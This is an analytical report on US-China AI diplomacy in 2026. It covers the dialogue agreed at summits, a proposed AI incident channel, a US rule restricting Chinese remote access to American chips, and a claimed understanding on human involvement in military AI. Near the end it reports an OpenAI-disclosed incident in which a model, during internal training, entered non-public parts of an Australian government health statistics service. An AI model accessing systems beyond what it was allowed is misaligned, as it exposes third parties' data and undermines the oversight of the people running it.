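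Bessent described the talks in terms that Chinese officials were unlikely to accept. According to Lawder, he told CNBC that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world". He added that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. Chinese scholars had been asking for an exchange on equal terms.

Chinese statements also suggested a wider range of subjects. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China interpreted this as leaving room for other safety issues. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She proposed narrower work, such as comparing methods of testing models, agreeing on the meaning of technical terms, and holding exercises for officials to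 practise responding to an AI emergency.

### The wait until September

Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed this timetable, and the first exchange took place about eighteen weeks after the summit. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander still described the dialogue as "proposed".

The public record does not explain the delay. Trade friction may have contributed. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) links to the newspaper's earlier report that He Lifeng raised concerns with Bessent about recent American trade curbs on China in a July video call. Neither government said that those curbs had held up the AI talks. Both may have waited for Xi's visit to Washington, where they would want something to announce. A September column in Jewish World Review cited a Reuters report that the dialogue could take place that month, around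 the summit.

### The New York round

He Lifeng met Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, in New York on Sunday 20 September. The Chinese readout, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), calls the trade consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. Its only sentence on AI confirms that the two teams discussed it but gives no topics or results.

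Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, quotes Bessent as describing a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". Bessent said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" and discussed how to put the Board of Trade into operation and set up a formal AI dialogue. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reports that they also discussed a communication channel for concerns about AI.

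On 24 September a MOFCOM spokesman, He Yadong, called the New York talks the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported. The talks were the eighth round of the trade consultations. The two countries had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, but outside that mechanism. MOFCOM did not attend the Geneva meeting, but it was now announcing the talks.

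The foreign ministry had announced the agreement in May, however, and neither ministry has publicly said which of them is in charge. The Chinese readout of the New York round also names only He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer. The technical ministries that had gone to Geneva may also have sent people, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone with technical knowledge of advanced models took part.

### The two texts from Washington

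Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House released the American account of the state visit, its *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI in full. Xinhua published the Chinese government's list on the 26th in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

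| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

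Apart from the name, the two passages are nearly identical, so officials had probably negotiated the wording in advance, as they had for the nuclear statement in 2024. Trump had been promoting the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On 29 September he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presents this as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. In the American text, the term is only another name for AI, so it does not limit the dialogue to such systems.

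The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term. Nothing in the Chinese text supports this, and it refers to AI throughout. Two days later, Beijing still referred to AI when it called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The small difference over the date could have mattered, because "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October, while "in November" fixed the month. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange of a dialogue they were only then announcing, which suggests that they counted New York as the first. The Korea Times thought the date pointed to the meeting Trump and Xi were expected to hold in Shenzhen, at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. The texts do not mention Shenzhen in connection with AI,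 and officials could have held the exchange separately.

The phrase "risks and benefits" is broader than the focus on risk and safety that the Biden administration had wanted in Geneva. The change may not have been a concession to China, since the Trump administration had itself stressed the opportunities of AI since 2025. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control. This reverses the positions in Geneva, where the Americans were the ones worried about runaway AI.

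Neither passage names the officials who would lead the dialogue, the agencies that would take part or the risks they would discuss. China's eight-point list also does not reaffirm the nuclear statement.

### A channel for AI incidents

The incident channel was the most practical of the AI agreements, though the two governments had only agreed to create it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated on the channel in New York and that commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

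The argument for such a channel is that the source and purpose of a cyberattack are hard to identify. Xiao had warned in May that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system in the other for a deliberate attack. If an American company's system accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing decided how to respond. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Chen that the two governments could set up a "no-blame" hotline for such incidents. Without that condition, officials would have good reason to keep quiet, because reporting an accident could look like admitting responsibility.

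Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether a failure to call was a breach of the agreement. Their military hotline is a discouraging precedent, since American officials have complained that the Chinese often did not answer it.

Xinhua reported that the two armed forces would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The published texts do not specify which channel officials should use if a military AI system caused an incident.

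### The trade terms of the same days

The presidents approved the AI dialogue together with a larger set of trade agreements from the same New York meeting. The two governments described the trade agreements less consistently than the AI items.

The two sides had agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Xinhua called this an "arrangement" for a reciprocal reduction. The White House described only a consensus on "recommendations" for more favourable treatment of non-sensitive goods, which implies that further decisions were necessary. Even with a firm commitment, the reductions would be modest, since the Section 301 tariffs of Trump's first term covered Chinese goods worth more than twelve times as much.

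The Board of Trade began operating that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The board also set up a working group on barriers to agricultural trade. The White House said that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years.

The most important trade item for technology was the extension of the truce. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) had reported in May that the truce would run until November 2026. Without an extension, the American affiliates rule and China's October 2025 rare earth controls could both have returned in the month set for the next AI exchange. The Chinese text records the "extension of the outcomes" of the Kuala Lumpur consultations, the basis of the Busan truce, but does not give its length.

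Beijing had wanted the extension for some time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Xi was trying to prolong the truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. With those aims, Beijing would have had reason to agree to an AI dialogue even if it expected little from it, because a cooperative summit would make new restrictions less likely. The published texts do not make either agreement depend on the other.

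The White House said the two countries were still working on rare earth shortages so that shipments would "return to appropriate levels". China had already promised in May to address these shortages. It therefore still had rare earths as leverage in the trade talks when AI was added to the agenda.

### Were chip controls discussed?

There is no public confirmation that the two sides discussed the controls on advanced chips in New York or at the September summit. The Chinese list of eight points, MOFCOM's summary of the New York round and The Korea Times' detailed account of the American fact sheet do not mention the controls. But these all summarize what the governments agreed on, so they might omit a discussion of chips that ended without agreement.

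The evidence from May is a little stronger. Three people familiar with the preparations told Chen that discussions in Beijing could include American chip controls and the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to limit China's access to semiconductor supply chains. China had already protested against the bill, and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group called the summit "a really crucial window" for Beijing to get an American commitment to stop it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined Trump's delegation, which also suggested that chips might be on the agenda.

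During that summit, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Bessent told CNBC that he did not know about the approvals and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, according to Lawder. Formally, then, the official in charge of the AI talks was not responsible for licensing AI chips. But in 2025 he had called the H20 a "negotiating chip", so this division of responsibility had not stopped him from bargaining over export controls.

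The truce extension also shows that the negotiators in New York discussed at least one important export control, the affiliates rule. If the extension covered all the Kuala Lumpur terms, as the Chinese wording implies, they agreed to keep that rule suspended at the same meeting where they held their first AI dialogue. They could have done so without discussing Nvidia's processors.

The Board of Trade is a less likely place to discuss chips, since it covers only non-sensitive goods. Chinese officials could still raise chips with Bessent through the wider trade channel, as He Lifeng had raised other American measures in July.

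### Senior officials and the price of a concession

Bessent and He Lifeng were much more senior than the officials who led the 2024 Geneva talks. They dealt directly with the two presidents, who endorsed their work on AI within a week of the New York round. Trade negotiators also meet regularly because tariffs and suspensions expire, so AI is more likely to stay on the agenda. CBS News reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to prevent disputes from escalating.

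MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that delegations pair senior officials with people who understand the technology. The summit provided the senior officials, but neither government announced who the technical experts would be.

The greater worry among American analysts was that the same negotiators could now trade AI safety against chips. Singer, who opposed any "chips for safety" deal, wanted the talks to stay on extreme risks. In September, *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued more broadly against giving up advantages in technology for "tactical stability". The Jewish World Review column also opposed a "package deal". It said the talks would be a success if each government learned what the other feared about AI and was doing in response.

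Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees. He thinks Washington should consider loosening its export controls in return for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. In his view, putting AI into the trade channel could be an advantage, because trade officials are used to bargaining of this kind. But Washington would still have trouble checking China's promises, and the dialogue announced in September provided only for an exchange of views, with no means of verification.

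Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group worries more that tighter controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Domino Theory quotes his criticism of a policy memo in which Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, supported both stricter controls and deeper safety talks. Triolo wrote that publicly presenting Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". If he is right, moving the AI dialogue to another department would not protect it from the chip dispute, which had already intruded on the talks in Geneva.

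The risk also depends on what the two governments ask of each other. MacCarthy and Schonander favour a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiated commitments. Explaining how to test a model for dangerous abilities helps both countries, so an official who does so has little reason to demand chips or rare earths in return. A limit on what a country's developers may build would be a concession, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in exchange. The September agreements were of the modest kind, so they gave Bessent and He little to bargain over.

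A breakdown of the truce could still halt the AI dialogue, as arms sales to Taiwan had halted the arms control talks in 2024. Kimmel had advised keeping chips in the economic channels and AI safety outside them. The same officials now handled both, so those responsible for the AI dialogue would encounter a new American chip restriction first as a trade grievance.

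## A new chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting, November and December 2026

On 10 November 2026, Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York describing what he wanted from the AI dialogue. Six days later, the US government released a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so it tested whether a new restriction would stop the two governments from talking about AI.

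### Bessent's plan for the dialogue

Bessent wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report of the speech. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

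This plan was closer to what Chinese scholars had asked for than the one Bessent described in May, when he wanted to write American practices and values into a protocol and "roll those out to the world". He now spoke of an exchange, and one of the subjects he named, methods of testing models, was among those Xiao Qian had proposed before the dialogue existed. But he was describing American hopes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue referred only to risks and benefits, not to these areas of work.

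Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Trump had shown less enthusiasm for restraint. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, although comparing test methods would not require any.

### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on it in a foreign data centre and sending the work over the internet. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to its export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Although Nvidia could not sell its most powerful chips in China, Chinese firms could therefore lawfully rent time on them in Thai or Malaysian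 data centres, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule treats a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies to an operator that bought its chips to serve other customers and later switches to Chinese customers.

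BIS will decide these applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial it applies to the most advanced chips bound for China. Operators that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal. The rule exempts American-owned companies there if the exporter reports the transactions. BIS also warned that it might take action against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

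In two smaller changes to earlier policies, BIS made it harder for chip designers in China and some other countries to show foreign factories that a processor is not a restricted AI chip, and formally cancelled the January 2025 framework that had sorted countries into three tiers. That framework had also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

BIS justified the rule mainly on security grounds, saying that rented computing power could help China develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. But it also wrote that the restrictions would undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced AI models, without limiting this to military models, which gives Beijing's containment argument some support. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows each user,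 because it did not consider them the same threat. Chinese companies can therefore keep renting chips for these systems, a very large civilian use, but not for training a medical model above the threshold.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS set the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this total applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", connected to share work as if they were one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing Chinese customers' work between linked sites. The rule covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory as a separate product.

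The H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

A data centre can give Chinese companies the use of up to 758 H200s and stay below the limit. For the older A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, the limit is about 2,400 chips. Two linked sites with 400 H200s each would need a licence, because their combined total is about 12.7 million TPP. TPP measures speed, so the total depends on the amount of hardware, not on how many hours customers use it.

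The cancelled framework would have let each middle-tier country buy 790 million TPP over three years, about 66 times the new threshold. The comparison is inexact because the old limit covered a whole country's purchases, while the new one covers an operator's Chinese business. Still, the new threshold is low enough to affect fairly small clusters of chips. It may change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on both the number and the method of adding up linked sites.

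One reason to restrict the renting of H200s in Malaysia while licensing their sale to China is that BIS can choose the buyer and limit the quantity when it licenses a sale. The Federal Register conditions for licensed chip sales to China cap the volume at half of what is shipped of the same product to customers in the United States, and require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. Another reason is that the rental market included newer chips, which Washington was not willing to license for China.

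### The Treasury's part in the rule

In a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also leading the American side of the AI dialogue. If that description is accurate, he almost certainly knew about the rule when he gave his speech in New York.

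The Treasury may not have been the only driving force. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cites two people familiar with the process who said the Commerce Department was completing the rule, and suggests the rule could help the department answer its critics. Bessent had also publicly described how his views on chip restrictions differed from those of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, may have wanted to make clear who was responsible for a rule that would annoy both Beijing and the chip industry.

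When the Commerce Department revoked the licences of Huawei's suppliers in May 2024, a week before the Geneva talks, it was plausible that one part of the government had not considered another's diplomacy. That does not explain the November 2026 rule, because the Treasury was reportedly responsible for both the rule and the talks. Its leaders either thought the dialogue could survive the rule or considered the rule worth the risk.

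Domestic politics probably influenced the timing. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy, and Stanciuc reports that calls for tighter controls had grown after Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known critic of such controls, left Nvidia the week before. The administration may also have wanted a stronger position before the summit. However, no official has publicly described the rule as a bargaining chip, although Bessent described the H20 that way in 2025.

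In the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027, the date to which the two governments had extended their trade truce. The administration was therefore still observing that part of the truce when it introduced a control that the truce's suspensions did not cover.

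### China's protests

Both Chinese ministries that had dealt publicly with the AI talks protested on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that MOFCOM accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. It asked the United States to return to consultation and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

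Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American rules that bind people outside the United States. China had used the same approach for its minerals in December 2024 and its rare earths in October 2025.

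Neither ministry's reported remarks mention the AI dialogue. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan, so it had a recent precedent for punishing Washington by refusing to talk. This time, two days before the summit, it instead threatened unspecified countermeasures on trade and asked for more discussion.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) noted that day that MOFCOM gave no details of what it might do. In December 2024 the ministry had banned some mineral exports to the United States one day after new chip controls, but this time its first response was only a warning. Reuters' 20 November report on the results of the summit mentions no countermeasure.

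That is weak evidence that Beijing decided to let the matter drop. The rule took effect despite the warning, so China could still argue that Washington had "insisted". Chinese companies might also keep their existing services until the 90 days ended in February, which gave Beijing time to negotiate before deciding whether to respond. It had a good reason to wait, because retaliating in the week it hosted the APEC summit would have spoiled an event it wanted to succeed.

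### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the afternoon of 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

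Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. His published remarks do not mention chips or export controls. He asked only that the two sides address each other's trade concerns and manage disagreements they could not settle immediately. The Chinese accounts of the Woodside and Lima meetings had included his criticism of American technology restrictions.

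The meeting therefore went ahead despite the rule, and the two sides still discussed AI. Beijing left the complaint to its two ministries and kept it out of Xi's published remarks. He may have objected in private, since readouts are selective. But the meeting was an obvious occasion for China to show that new chip restrictions would end cooperation on AI, and it instead published a call for closer coordination.

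The summit is a weaker test of the AI dialogue. China was hosting APEC and had months of preparation and its prestige at stake, so it had much more to lose by cancelling the meeting over a chip rule than by postponing a working session on AI. Both governments also needed to discuss the truce before it expired in January. A president willing to meet under those conditions might still tell his officials to avoid a technical exchange.

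The United States and China also disagreed about global rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the APEC leaders' meeting to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes him warning that regulation could hamper innovation. His position conflicted with China's long-standing wish for international rules, but not necessarily with a dialogue in which the two governments share information without accepting common regulations.

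According to the Chinese readout, Trump proposed more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua translated his preferred term for AI literally but used the ordinary Chinese word for AI in Xi's remarks. Its account of the September White House meeting had used the ordinary word in both men's remarks. The change probably reflects what Trump said rather than any Chinese acceptance of the term.

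BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed to set basic limits for AI safety. This claim needs caution because neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's later description of the meeting mentions "minimum guardrails". The article also reports that the two sides agreed to maintain the truce, but Reuters wrote a day later that it was still undecided whether the truce would continue.

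### The understanding on military AI

The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes three versions of the commitment. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). In the second, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

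The first of these versions would require a human to take part when a system chooses targets for a small drone, because choosing targets is a military decision. The other two might allow the drone to act alone, because a single strike might not count as a "major" action. Bessent did not define "major", and he was speaking in an interview rather than reading an agreed text.

| Point | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Military AI understanding, November 2026 |
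|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Control" | Involvement |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any" military decisions, or only "major" actions |
| American account | White House readout | Bessent's television interview |
| Chinese account | The same principle in two official texts | A general call by Xi for human control of AI |
| Means of checking | None | None described |

The understanding is much broader than the nuclear statement because it would also apply to conventional forces. It might also cover a large cyberattack by AI agents, though Bessent did not address that. But "involvement" could be a weaker requirement than "control", since an officer who approves a long list of targets without time to examine them is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

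It also has a weaker public basis. In Lima, both governments published nearly the same sentence, but the Chinese readout from Shenzhen does not confirm Bessent's account. It contains no reference to military decisions and attributes the call for human control to Xi alone. Xi had made a similar call for people to keep control of AI technology in Washington in September, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout of that meeting. His sentence in Shenzhen is therefore poor evidence of a new military commitment.

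Bessent could still be right despite the omission, since China had also left military AI out of its main readout from Lima and included it only in a separate overview. Xi may have agreed to the principle in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more specific than it was. A Chinese statement using the word "military" would settle the question.

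Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, but Reuters does not report what they were. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The arrangement would also be as hard to check as the nuclear statement.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips, so the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that remote access "has been curtailed". By his account, the administration obtained the military understanding without loosening its chip controls. If Xi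 did agree to it, he did so on the day a new chip control took effect. He had also accepted the nuclear statement in 2024 while American restrictions remained in force.

### The November exchange and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the exchange the two governments had promised for November took place. EconoTimes reported that they had not announced a date by 17 November. Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview describes a separate session of the AI dialogue.

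Bessent and He Lifeng, who had held the first exchange in New York, were both in Shenzhen, so they could have met on AI there. The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, because their September announcements did not specify who would attend or how long it would last. However, Ng reports that on the day of the summit MOFCOM announced the Board of Trade's first meeting, held by video on 13 November. If officials had held a formal AI session by then, the ministry would probably have announced that too.

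The incident channel was also unfinished. Bessent said either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes, public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what the two sides should do after a warning. Staffing matters because a treasury official, a diplomat and a military officer would have different information and could reach different people in an emergency.

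An incident OpenAI disclosed shows how hard it could be to set the threshold. The company said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If a model had done the same to a Chinese government service, Washington would have had to decide whether an intrusion without apparent harm was "serious". Beijing might have discovered the intrusion first and taken it for espionage.

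Such a warning would also depend on the company telling its own government promptly. The published descriptions of the channel do not mention any requirement for companies to do so. American officials could therefore learn about an incident too late to warn anyone, even if the channel itself worked.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China still lacked shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even those. The two governments could begin by agreeing on the definition of an incident, since that would not require them to describe how any model works.

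### The agenda for Miami

Trump and Xi left most of their trade business unfinished in Shenzhen and expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. American officials had said beforehand that they would not announce agreements in Shenzhen on the Board of Trade's tariff cuts, and Reuters reported that the cuts and the future of the truce would probably be left to the Miami meeting. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results in farm trade could build trust.

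The presidents had no published agenda for AI in Miami. According to the Chinese readout, they had agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". That plan could include the dialogue. They could also use the Miami meeting to publish a joint sentence on military AI or name the officials responsible for the incident channel.

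The deadlines after the summit were all connected with trade restrictions:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | End of the trade truce and of the suspension of the affiliates rule |
| 19 January 2027 | End of public comments on the remote-access rule |
| 17 February 2027 | End of the 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies |

The negotiators would therefore have less than four weeks after Miami to extend the truce. Without an extension, the restrictions both sides suspended in Busan could return. MOFCOM's threat of countermeasures over remote access would still stand, but BIS could ease that dispute by granting licences to data centres before the February deadline.
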